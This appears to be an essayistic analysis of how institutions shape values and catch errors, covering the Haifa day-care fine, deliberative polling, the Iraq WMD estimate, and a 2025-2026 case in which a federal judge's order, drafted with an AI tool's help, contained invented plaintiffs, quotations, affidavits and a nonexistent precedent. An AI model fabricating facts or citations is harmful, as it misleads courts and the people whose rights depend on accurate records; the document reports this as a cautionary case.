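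Kant argued that even a nation of devils could organize a state if they were intelligent, which suggests that institutions can work by changing behaviour alone. This view is attractive because nobody has to know how to improve people. Its weakness is that the devils protect one another only because each has something to fear from the rest. They have no reason to protect someone who poses no threat, such as Carrie Buck, whom Virginia sterilized after the Supreme Court upheld its sterilization law in 1927. The rules also need constant enforcement, since by assumption the devils never improve.

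Hobbes and Kant both wanted institutions to do more than constrain behaviour. Hobbes wanted the sovereign to control which doctrines people taught, because he thought actions follow from opinions. Kant thought a good constitution could be expected to improve a people's morals, rather than the other way round.

In *Alignment is social*, a talk to AI researchers, the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield (2025) gives institutions a much larger role in shaping what people think. She argues that human groups survive by agreeing on which acts are acceptable, and that this agreement shapes what individuals think. She rejects the idea that people already have their values and institutions only add them up. Her examples of institutions range from courts and legislatures to a conversation at work about whether a colleague should have left the milk out. People learn what their group accepts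 partly by watching what its members punish.

Hadfield gives the example of a worker who earns a fixed sum for every box he carries across a room. Someone puts a vase in his path. His contract doesn't mention vases, but he walks around the vase because he can imagine losing his job, having to pay for the damage or looking like an idiot. The example shows how much people rely on their sense of what others will accept when no rule covers a situation. But a purely self-interested person would also walk around the vase, so to show that institutions change values, a study has to distinguish people who have only learned what others accept from people who have come to accept it themselves.

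If Hadfield is right, institutions can correct values, but they can also teach bad ones. Virginia's legislature and the U.S. Supreme Court both told Virginians that sterilising people like Carrie Buck was acceptable. Successful teaching also makes people's values more alike, so fewer people are left to object if the lesson is wrong.

### Same-sex marriage

In June 2015, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that same-sex couples have a right to marry. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017), Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck used the case to test whether a ruling changes what people think or only what they believe others think.

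ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms* describes an experiment with more than 1,600 people, run before the Court ruled on same-sex marriage. Some read an article saying that the Court would probably rule in favour, and others read that it probably would not. Those who expected a favourable ruling thought other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage, and were more supportive themselves.

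The real ruling had a narrower effect. Tankard and Paluck surveyed the same 1,063 people five times, from March 2015 until late July, four weeks after the decision. After the ruling, participants perceived more support for same-sex marriage among other Americans, but their own opinions did not change. Separate data comparing different people before and after the ruling showed the same pattern. The team wrote in Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* that personal opinions don't change after a Supreme Court decision, but perceptions of social norms sometimes change dramatically.

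This is a change in a factual belief about other people. It can still matter a great deal, since a man who thinks most of his neighbours would disapprove may stop insulting gay couples. But this constrains his behaviour, and the constraint would presumably weaken if he came to think his neighbours agreed with him. Four weeks is also a short time for anyone's values to change.

Eugene Ofosu, a psychologist at McGill University, and his colleagues compared anti-gay bias before and after each state legalised same-sex marriage. Before the federal ruling, 35 states and Washington, DC, had done so at different times over 11 years. According to Pacific Standard's *Legalizing Gay Marriage Reduced Homophobia*, one of the two data sets came from about a million visitors to Project Implicit, a website that tests people for bias. The researchers measured explicit bias, which people admit to, and implicit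 bias, which shows up in quick, automatic associations. Both were already falling, and they fell roughly twice as fast after a state legalised same-sex marriage.

States legalised same-sex marriage on different dates, which makes this better evidence than a single national trend. A popular television programme, for example, would affect all the states at once, not each one around its own date of legalisation. But a state may legalise same-sex marriage just when its residents' attitudes are starting to change faster. One of the researchers, Hehman, acknowledged in a statement from McGill University (2019) that "it is possible the effect goes in both directions." People who choose to take a bias test online may also differ from everyone else.

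In the remaining 15 states, which never legalised same-sex marriage themselves, anti-gay bias rose after the federal ruling, according to the abstract reprinted in *Same-sex marriage legalization reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias* (Bownds, 2019). Hehman suggests that support in those states was not yet high enough for a majority to accept the ruling. This may also help explain why Tankard and Paluck found no change in opinions, because a national sample mixes states where bias was falling faster with states where it was rising.

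*Perceived psychosocial impacts of legalized same-sex marriage*, a review of research on how legalisation affected gay and bisexual people, describes Flores and Barclay's theory of four possible public responses to a change in marriage law. The law can reduce support (backlash), increase it (legitimacy), have little effect on attitudes (consensus) or polarise the public (polarisation). The review finds that research generally supports legitimacy. Ofosu's early-legalising states fit that pattern, while the other 15 look more like a backlash.

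These results point to a problem for review by outsiders. In *Moore v. Dempsey*, federal judges could help because the local mob had no hold on them, but local people may be least willing to learn from a decision made outside their community. The federal ruling let couples marry in all 15 states, so it worked as a constraint and corrected the marriage laws there. It did not correct the residents' values, since the prejudice behind the old laws seems to have grown.

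### A fine for late parents

The best-known evidence that a constraint can weaken a good motive comes from a 1998 study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with the children when parents were late. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pickups for four weeks, then introduced a fine in six randomly chosen centres. Parents who came ten or more minutes late paid 10 shekels per child, a little under three dollars, when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The money went to the owner, not the teacher. The centres dropped the fine without explanation after 12 weeks, and the researchers kept counting for another four.

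| Late pickups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled in the centres that introduced a fine. It stayed high after the fine ended, and rose slightly, though that rise could have been chance. The four centres without a fine showed no reliable change.

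Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. In one, the fine changed what parents felt they owed the teacher. Before the fine, a teacher who stayed late was doing them a favour, and decent people don't take advantage of a favour. The fine turned the extra time into a service with a price, and parents bought as much of it as they liked. If this explanation is right, the fine damaged a value, and the damage lasted after the fine was removed.

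In the other explanation, the parents' values never changed. The contract did not mention what would happen to parents who were often late, so they held back for fear of a serious penalty, such as the centre expelling their child. The small fine showed them that the owner was lenient. They were late more and more often as they found that nothing else happened, and they had no reason to stop when the fine was removed.

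Gneezy and Rustichini say they cannot decide between the two from their data, and they did not ask parents about their motives. Another of their experiments gives some support to the first explanation. They paid students 60 shekels to take an IQ test of 50 questions, and those promised an extra tenth of a shekel for each right answer did worse than those promised nothing extra. Merely mentioning a small payment may therefore change how people see a task. But the explanation based on favours does not easily account for the last four weeks, when the service had no price again. To explain that period, they have to add a further norm, that something once sold stays a commodity, and they admit that using three norms to explain three facts is not ideal.

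The Haifa study also shows a limit of the removal test. The change in behaviour outlasted the fine, but this could be because parents cared less about the teachers or because they had learned something about the owner.

Fines don't always have this effect. The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pickups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. It gives three reasons for the difference from Haifa. The town designed the fine with a working group that included parents, justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff, and made it increase with the length of the delay and the parents' income. The town could also exclude a child in extreme cases, so the fine gave parents no reason to think that nothing worse could happen.

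Asnières changed all of these things at once, so nobody can tell which of them mattered, and other things may have changed between the two years. Lateness was also already rare there, at about 0.6% of pickups. The town did not drop its fine during the period studied, so the study can't show whether parents became more considerate or just more careful.

Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, tried to reproduce the Haifa result by describing similar situations to people in online surveys. In their initial results, people expected to be late less often when there was a fine, and the fine did not change how they judged lateness morally. Answers about a hypothetical day-care centre are weak evidence of how real parents behave. Still, the Haifa result should count as one possible effect of a small institutional penalty, not as a general law about fines.

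Comparisons between institutions and shut-off valves need care. A valve does not make gas more likely to leak, but a penalty for corrupt officials might make bribery more likely if it leads honest officials to weigh bribery against the penalty instead of seeing it as something they would never do.

### A weekend of discussion and the year after

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of citizens, brings them together to discuss the issues, and surveys them again. The philosopher John Stuart Mill hoped this sort of experience would produce a lasting change in citizens. He called juries and local offices schools of public spirit because they made a citizen "weigh interests not his own".

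In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas at an event called America in One Room. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants read briefing papers with arguments for and against 47 policy proposals, discussed the proposals in groups of about 13 with a trained moderator, and questioned experts who disagreed with each other.

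Democrats and Republicans had started out far apart on 26 of the proposals. After the weekend they were reliably closer on 20 of these, compared with the control group, whose opinions hardly changed.

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before they can apply to return legally | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
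| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

Democrats and Republicans also came to feel warmer toward each other. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The people with the most extreme opinions warmed the most.

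Like-minded groups tend to become more extreme when they talk, as in the Colorado study. The Dallas groups mixed people of both parties, and the moderators made sure they heard arguments from each side. Participants gave their final opinions in confidential questionnaires, so nobody had to go along with a majority.

Some of the changes probably came from correcting factual errors. For example, Democrats turned against expensive proposals partly because of the national debt. On immigration, some participants talked about family members or friends who had no legal status, and opinions became more sympathetic. That looks more like a change in whose interests people cared about, although the survey can't separate this from the effect of new information. In other deliberative polls that tested information and discussion separately, people who received only the information changed their opinions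 little or not at all, so the discussion seems to have been necessary.

Most of these changes did not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again ten months later, during the presidential campaign. Participants' positions on the 26 proposals had moved most of the way back, and the remaining difference from the control group was too small to attribute to the weekend. Their feelings towards the other party had mostly reverted too, according to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022). By the removal test, the weekend changed people's views only while its conditions were in place.

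Participants' interest in politics did last. Ten months later, they were more likely than the control group to know which party controlled each chamber of Congress. They had not known this better at the end of the weekend, so they seem to have kept learning on their own. They were also more likely to think their opinions were worth listening to. A year after the event, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 points among participants and by 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues checked that this difference did not come from different kinds of people dropping out of the two groups, but participants had also been willing to spend a weekend discussing politics, which may set them apart in ways that a survey misses.

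This lasting effect is mostly a remedy for rational ignorance, and so for factual errors rather than value failures.

Fishkin and colleagues reply that fading opinions don't matter if the poll is meant to advise a government, because the advice is what participants think just after the discussion, before they go back to their usual friends and news sources. That is a reasonable defence, but it means the poll only records people's views while they are listening to both sides, before their ordinary loyalties return. A government using the poll would have to decide soon after the discussion, and hold a new one whenever the question came up again.

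## Iraq's weapons: why many intelligence agencies made the same mistake

A government deciding whether to go to war needs advice that has already stood up to disagreement, and the United States has a formal procedure for producing it. More than a dozen American agencies collect or analyse intelligence, and on major questions they write a joint National Intelligence Estimate. According to *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004), this estimate is supposed to be their most authoritative assessment of a subject.

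The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report by a presidential commission, describes the procedure. Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, led the commission. (WMD means weapons of mass destruction, which are nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.) A senior officer normally oversees the draft, and every agency reviews it and sends a representative to debate it. An agency that still disagrees can add a written dissent. Outside readers then examine the draft, and a board under the director of the CIA approves it. The procedure combines redundancy, since several agencies study the same target, with a series of reviews.

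A National Intelligence Estimate usually takes several months to produce. In September 2002, while Congress debated military action against Iraq, senators asked for one on Iraq's weapons within three weeks. The agencies had never written an estimate on that subject, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of a Senate report. They settled the text in one long meeting.

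### What the agencies claimed

The main claims appear in *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002). After the March 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of inspectors, checked them in Iraq.

| Subject | Estimate of October 2002 | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq had restarted its programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade (moderate confidence) | No attempt to restart it after 1991 |
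| Biological | Iraq had weapons, and factories on wheels to make more (high confidence) | Iraq had destroyed its weapons soon after the 1991 war; no mobile factories |
| Chemical | Iraq had weapons (high confidence), probably 100 to 500 tonnes, much of it made in the past year | Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stock in 1991; no credible sign of later production |
| Drones | Probably meant to spread biological agents | One model for reconnaissance and another for electronic warfare |
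| Missiles | Some could fly beyond the United Nations limit of 150 km | Correct |

Almost all the agencies' errors overestimated Iraq's weapons. If the agencies had made their mistakes independently, some would probably have underestimated them.

### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001, the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of strong aluminium tubes. Such tubes could serve as the spinning part of a gas centrifuge, which separates out the kind of uranium a bomb needs, or as the bodies of small rockets.

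The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tubes were for centrifuges. The Energy Department, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were for rockets. The tubes were too narrow to work well in a centrifuge, so Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines to make one bomb a year. Iraq was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000 machines, and the department pointed out that no country secretly building a bomb had ever run so many.

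The CIA's main support came from the National Ground Intelligence Center, the Army's experts on conventional weapons, who judged it highly unlikely that the tubes were for rockets. Two separate groups of specialists now seemed to agree, and the CIA grew more confident. But the centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's 81-millimetre rocket, which the tubes matched exactly, including the wall thickness. The Energy Department had circulated the rocket's measurements in August 2001, and Iraq had told international inspectors in 1996 that it used this alloy in its rockets.

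In early September 2002, a CIA officer suggested finding the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused, on the grounds that the tubes were for centrifuges.

When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the Army's analysts called this "a poorly disguised cover story". A statement favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. Iraq would have said the tubes were for rockets if they were, and probably also if it was hiding centrifuges. Its statement was therefore nearly worthless as evidence, and certainly should not have counted in favour of centrifuges.

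The agencies, including the Energy Department, all agreed that Iraq could build centrifuges from the tubes, and this narrower agreement also misled people. The CIA mentioned it when telling senior officials about the dispute, and many analysts at the CIA and DIA took it as a sign that Iraq had restarted its programme. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the tubes were for rockets. Iraq's engineers had asked for unusually precise tubes partly to make the rockets more accurate and partly because they were afraid of their boss.

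### Curveball

Almost all the evidence for mobile germ factories came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum, whom the Americans code-named Curveball. German intelligence questioned him but would not let American officers do so. It passed its notes to the Pentagon's human intelligence office, the Defense HUMINT Service, which circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001.

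Analysts treated single reports from three other sources as corroboration. One source took back his account in 2003. Another had come to the Americans through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein. Defense HUMINT warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it did not recall his report, and analysts were using it again by July. In the estimate, the agencies attributed the factories to "multiple sensitive sources". The effective-number formula counts a hundred reports from the same liar as one report.

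Nobody took responsibility for checking the informant known as Curveball. Defense HUMINT officials considered their office a mere "conduit" and left analysts to decide whether to believe him. The analysts found his descriptions detailed and technically feasible, but a well-informed liar could have given similar descriptions.

Intelligence agencies had warnings about Curveball. An American officer who met him in 2000 noticed that he was hung over and spoke excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service had said he spoke none. In April 2002, another allied service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it still believed much of his story. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the path that his trucks supposedly used, but analysts suggested that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites.

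That autumn, an official of the service handling Curveball told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be inventing things. On 19 December, one of the division chief's staff argued heatedly with the CIA's analyst of Iraqi biological weapons at a meeting to decide how far to trust the source. The analyst won, largely because the official who had called the meeting regarded her as the expert on the case. Nobody had told Secretary of State Colin Powell about the doubts when he described the mobile factories to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The division chief says he warned the CIA's deputy director and director before the speech, but the deputy director does not remember this and the director denies it.

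Investigators later found that Curveball had lost his job in 1995 and was outside Iraq during a fatal 1998 accident he claimed to have seen. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004.

Curveball's story also affected the chemical estimate. A senior analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been moving towards the view that Iraq had little chemical programme left, until Curveball's reports pushed them back. They reasoned that a country hiding germ factories was probably hiding chemical ones too. Readers of the estimate would have seen two alarming findings that seemed to support each other, without knowing that one was partly based on the other.

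### The lesson of 1991

In November 1990, shortly before the Gulf War, the agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s. After the war, they discovered a much larger programme, closer to success than almost anyone had expected. In 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law defected, Iraq admitted to a biological programme that the agencies had also badly underestimated. Analysts concluded that Iraq was very good at hiding weapons and that they must not be fooled again. Analysts in different agencies could reach this belief without copying one another, just as the students made the same geometrical mistake in separate programs.

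The belief influenced which evidence intelligence officers accepted. When several informants said that Iraq had no such weapons, the officers dismissed this as disinformation. A CIA memorandum argued that years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors showed how well Iraq had hidden the mobile factories.

The chemical estimate depended mostly on satellite pictures of a distinctive type of tanker truck, which had accompanied chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts inferred that the trucks were moving chemical weapons again, so the army must already have them, so Iraq must have restarted production. If each step were 80% likely given the one before, the conclusion would be only 51% likely. The agencies did not carry the uncertainty of each conclusion into the next, an error the WMD Commission calls "layering". The trucks might have been carrying water or fighting fires. Analysts also thought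 that traffic had increased from March 2002, when American satellites began photographing the sites more often.

Saddam had ordered the weapons destroyed in 1991, after UN inspections proved more thorough than he had expected. He wanted the UN to lift its economic sanctions, but he also wanted Iran to think he was still dangerous, so he obstructed inspectors who had little left to find. Probably only six or seven officials knew, and his own generals were surprised when he told them in December 2002. In twelve years, the American agencies produced no paper that considered the possibility that he had destroyed the weapons. The intelligence officer responsible for the region told the commission that it would have been very hard to publish one, even as an exercise in arguing the other side.

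Allied governments made the same mistake, but their agreement was less independent than it looked at the time. Allied services exchange reports without naming their sources, so one service could hear a claim from two allies that had both got it from the same man. The commission gives this as one reason Western intelligence services were nearly unanimous.

### How reasonable the mistake was

Three official inquiries mostly agreed on what went wrong. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that the estimate's main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". It blamed groupthink at the CIA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*. In Britain the same month, a review under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, found that many British sources had come into doubt after the war. It also thought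 British assessors might have overcompensated for earlier underestimates of Iraq.

The Silberman–Robb commission called the episode "a major intelligence failure". In its view, analysts reasonably suspected that Iraq had weapons, but the suspicion became a presumption, and they then demanded proof that Iraq did not have them. It thought the agencies should have been "less wrong" and more open about how little they knew.

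The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006) that the inquiries exaggerated what better methods could have achieved. Saddam had used chemical weapons, lied about his programmes and endured years of sanctions instead of cooperating fully. The most plausible explanation was that he had something to hide, and nobody offered a convincing account of why an innocent ruler would behave that way. Analysts interpreted ambiguous evidence according to what seemed plausible, as scientists do. Jervis thinks better analysis would have reached the same conclusion with less confidence. He also objects to the word groupthink, psychologists' term for the pressure to conform in small, close-knit groups, because the people who were wrong about Iraq worked in many agencies and several countries.

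Some arithmetic supports both Jervis and the commission. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that Iraq has weapons, and that a search would find them 20% of the time if they existed. A fruitless search multiplies the odds by 0.8, from 9:1 to 7.2:1, so she should still be 88% sure. After ten independent fruitless searches, she should be only about 49% sure. Real searches are not independent, since weapons hidden well enough to escape one will probably escape the next, so her confidence should fall more slowly. She can therefore reasonably go on suspecting Iraq for a long time. But if she treats each failed search as proof of good hiding, her confidence never falls.

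### The dispute over political pressure

Many critics suspected that the agencies had told President George W. Bush's administration what it wanted to hear. The WMD Commission found no evidence of this, and the analysts it interviewed all said that political pressure had not changed their judgments. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, notes that the Senate's 2004 report offers no evidence of it either. Butler reached a similar conclusion about the British assessments.

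The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the change between earlier assessments and the October estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. The change was large. In December 2000, the agencies saw no major steps towards restarting the nuclear programme, and in early 2002 they put the chemical stockpile at 10 to 100 tonnes. But Curveball's reports and the argument over the tubes began before the September 2001 attacks and the campaign for war. Jervis points out that intelligence services in countries that opposed the invasion also thought Iraq had some banned weapons. So political pressure probably did not create the basic belief, though it may have discouraged people from questioning it.

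The analysts' denials are weak evidence about this subtler kind of pressure, because people often don't notice what influences them, as Milgram's experiment with dissenting peers showed. The Energy Department's representative told the commission that there had been no pressure to agree that Iraq was restarting its programme. But he admitted that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say it wasn't. A former senior intelligence officer said the department's position had "made sense politically but not substantively".

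An analyst who believed Curveball made a factual error, but one who kept quiet about doubts to please the White House committed a value failure, because he would presumably be ashamed of that motive on reflection. The motive would also be a common cause of error, since every agency that contributed to the estimate works for the same president. Adding another agency would not help if its director also wanted to keep the president's favour.

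Politicians can also misuse honest intelligence. The commission's mandate did not cover whether this had happened, and the Senate committee left the question for later reports. When the committee released the last of them in 2008, its chairman, Jay Rockefeller, accused the administration of presenting intelligence as fact when it was "unsubstantiated, contradicted, or even non-existent" (FAS, *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*).

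The agencies themselves had published a more confident version of their secret estimate. According to *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, another chapter of the 2004 Senate report, the director of the CIA issued the public paper three days after the secret one. The secret text begins "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, while the public one, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), begins "Iraq has continued". The public paper also omits the agencies' admission, near the start of the secret text, that they lack specific information on many key aspects of the programmes.

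### Who dissented, and why it made little difference

Three agencies recorded dissents. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research thought the evidence did not "add up to a compelling case" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department disagreed about the tubes. Air Force intelligence, which knows more about drones than the other agencies, thought Iraq's were mainly for reconnaissance. All three were closer to the truth than the majority. But none of the recorded dissents disputed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, so readers saw only agreement on those subjects.

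The Energy Department agreed with the majority that Iraq had a nuclear programme but rejected the main reason, the tubes. It inferred the programme from Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and other machinery, and from reports that Iraq wanted uranium from Niger. The CIA and DIA did not think this evidence was enough without the tubes, and the State Department's bureau found neither argument convincing. If these three positions had one vote each, a two-to-one majority would conclude that Iraq had a nuclear programme, even though a two-to-one majority would also reject each argument for it. Readers of the estimate saw that "most agencies" agreed, and could easily miss that the nuclear specialists rejected the CIA's main argument.

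The uranium reports rested on forged documents. One of them mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. State Department analysts had called the claim "highly dubious", but their objection appeared in an annex on page 84 of a 90-page estimate. The American embassy in Rome received copies of the documents in October 2002. International inspectors recognised the forgery as soon as they saw them, but the CIA did not examine them properly for months.

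Each agency's vote also counted equally, however much it knew about the subject. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the agency that analyses satellite pictures both sided with the CIA on the tubes, although neither specialised in centrifuges. A senior intelligence official complained to the commission that the FBI's vote counted as much as the Energy Department's. A committee of experts on nuclear intelligence could have examined the dispute over the tubes, but it did not manage to meet in the weeks before the estimate was due.

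The dissenting agencies could put their objections in writing, but CIA officials who doubted Curveball could not enter a dissent, because only whole agencies can. Their doubts also seem to have become milder each time someone wrote them down or passed them to a superior.

### The reforms

Several reforms addressed these failures. Defense HUMINT began reissuing a fabricator's reports with the warning or recall notice attached. In September 2004, the CIA began describing its sources more fully, partly so that analysts could tell whether similar reports came from several sources or just one. The offices that run human sources now help draft estimates from the start and must confirm that the sources used are reliable.

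Congress went further in December 2004 with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which requires the agencies to set up ways of testing alternative explanations. The act also moved the job of coordinating the agencies from the head of the CIA to a new Director of National Intelligence. A 2007 directive requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, express their uncertainty and separate evidence from assumptions.

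There is little evidence that these changes worked. The WMD Commission wrote in 2005 that it was too early to judge the first of them. It also recorded that CIA analysts now accepted the tubes were for rockets, but that the agency had still not published a correction.

The best-known later test is a November 2007 estimate on Iran, in which the agencies reversed a judgment from two years earlier and concluded with high confidence that Iran had halted its work on nuclear weapons in 2003. They also explained what their levels of confidence meant. In 2015, the International Atomic Energy Agency likewise found that Iran's coordinated effort had ended around 2003, though some work had continued afterwards. The agencies had shown that they could abandon an alarming belief about a hostile government, but one good estimate can't show that the procedure improved. By 2007, analysts in every agency remembered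 being wrong about Iraq, which could have led them all to underestimate a threat, much as the memory of 1991 had led them to exaggerate one.

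## A federal judge's AI-drafted order and its reversal on appeal

Anyone can compare a court order with the papers in the case, whereas analysts could not compare Curveball's story with Iraq's own files. In July 2025, Mississippi's lawyers checked an order against the state this way and found that it included the names of people who had not sued, words the legislature had not written, and testimony from witnesses who may not exist.

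The case, *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, concerns a 2025 state law against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and colleges. The law bans compulsory diversity training and restricts teaching about a list of "divisive concepts". Teachers, students, parents and activist groups sued in June 2025, arguing that the law violated their freedom of speech and was too vague to follow.

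### The order and its replacement

Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Jackson, blocked the law on 20 July with a temporary restraining order, which usually lasts 14 days and keeps things as they are until a hearing. An appeal court later listed the order's errors, as reported in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026). The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and two defendants whom nobody had sued in those roles. It attributed to the law four phrases that do not appear in it, including "critical race theory". It cited sworn statements from four people who were not in the court record, and claimed without evidence that three colleges had already cancelled programmes because of the law.

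The day after the order, Magnolia Tribune's *Judge Wingate temporarily blocks anti-DEI law in Mississippi* (2025) repeated some of these errors, naming the three colleges and attributing the claim about them to the plaintiffs.

The state pointed out the errors on 22 July. Wingate withdrew the order the next day and replaced it with a corrected version dated 20 July. ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation* reports that the state, expecting an appeal, then asked him to keep both versions on the public docket so that the higher court would have a complete record. Wingate refused. According to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations*, he relied on a rule that lets judges correct clerical mistakes.

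The replacement order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 decision of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit. Reporters at Mississippi Today searched for the decision that month and could not find it. Weeks later, in August, Wingate nevertheless issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while the lawsuit continues, and incorporated the replacement order into it, including the citation of the nonexistent decision.

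### Wingate's explanation

In October 2025, Senate Judiciary Committee chairman Charles Grassley wrote to ask whether AI had played a part in the order. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk, one of the young lawyers who help judges with research and drafting, had used the AI tool Perplexity to summarise public documents from the case. He said that drafts in his office normally went through several levels of review, and he blamed "a lapse in human oversight" for the mistaken posting of this early one.

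This explains the first order but not the second. Wingate issued the replacement after the state had shown him that the original was unreliable, yet the replacement still cited *Cousins*. Either the replacement also went out without the review, or the reviewers missed a nonexistent case, which is among the easiest errors to find. Wingate did not mention *Cousins* in his letter, but he did say that the software his office uses to check citations contains AI, although his clerks verify its results.

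Wingate also said that a second clerk now independently reviews every draft before he sees it, and that a printed copy of each cited case must be attached to the final draft. The second rule should catch another nonexistent case like *Cousins*, but it would not catch an invented plaintiff, which someone has to find by reading the complaint.

### Two sets of grounds for the reversal

The state appealed the injunction to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi. In August 2026, a three-judge panel told the lawyers to be ready to discuss whether another judge should take over the case, partly because of the judge's use of AI, according to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use* (2026). At the hearing on 31 August, one of the panel's judges asked whether they could be confident that made-up citations had not affected the result,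 according to Brewer's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* (2026). Judge Jerry Smith's opinion dates the discovery of the *Cousins* citation to that hearing, 13 months after the reporters had questioned it.

On 22 October 2026 the panel vacated the injunction and ordered the chief district judge to reassign the case to another judge. Some of its reasons had nothing to do with AI. The plaintiffs had challenged the law before anyone enforced it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court required a judge in such a First Amendment case to work out everything the law covers, then ask whether its unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. If a law were unconstitutional in only three of a hundred situations, a judge could protect the people in those three but should not block the whole law.

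*Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use* (Stieber, 2026) quotes Smith's criticism that Wingate had dismissed this test as a "supposed" formality. Wingate thought the plaintiffs had met it by naming books and programmes that were "arguably on the chopping block". He would probably have been reversed on this point alone, even if he had written the whole order himself.

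The AI errors mattered more for the reassignment than for the reversal, since appeals courts often reverse an injunction and send the case back to the same judge. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) quotes the panel's concern that "an objective observer might question the impartiality of the proceedings". But Smith attributed both the reversal and the reassignment to "extraordinarily grave errors", which included the legal errors as well as the AI ones.

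### Whether the judge had a motive

Smith went further and accused Wingate of manipulating the law "apparently to satisfy a policy agenda", though he acknowledged that the AI might have done it. Bending the law to reach a result one wants is a value failure rather than a factual error like inventing a party.

The invented phrases and cancelled programmes made the law look worse than it was. This is weak evidence of a motive, because a chatbot helping to draft an order in the plaintiffs' favour would probably also invent support for them. Wingate's refusal to explain himself is slightly stronger evidence, but a judge who was merely embarrassed might have refused too.

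Kurt Engelhardt joined Smith's whole opinion, but the third judge, Catharina Haynes, agreed only with the final paragraph, which vacated the injunction and reassigned the case. Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026) reprints her short concurrence, which stressed that teachers must remain free to teach pupils not to discriminate. Ronald Reagan appointed both Smith and Wingate, so their dispute does not follow party lines. One could still suspect the panel of having its own agenda, since the Fifth Circuit has a conservative reputation and the law is a conservative cause. Haynes's vote somewhat eases that suspicion, because she agreed with the result without joining the accusation.

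The panel did not decide whether the law is constitutional. *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times) reports that the blocked parts of the law could take effect a week after the deadline for seeking a rehearing passes or the court refuses one. The panel did say that the plaintiffs were wrong to fear the law would ban lessons about Martin Luther King or the Ku Klux Klan. The teachers lost their injunction partly because of errors in Wingate's order that they had nothing to do with, and they now have to argue their case again before a new judge.

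### Which checks found the errors

| Check | What it found | Time after the first order |
|---|---|---|
| Review in Wingate's office | Missed the errors in the first order (skipped, by his account) and the nonexistent case in the second | – |
| The state's lawyers | False parties, quotations and sworn statements | Two days |
| Reporters | The nonexistent case | Days |
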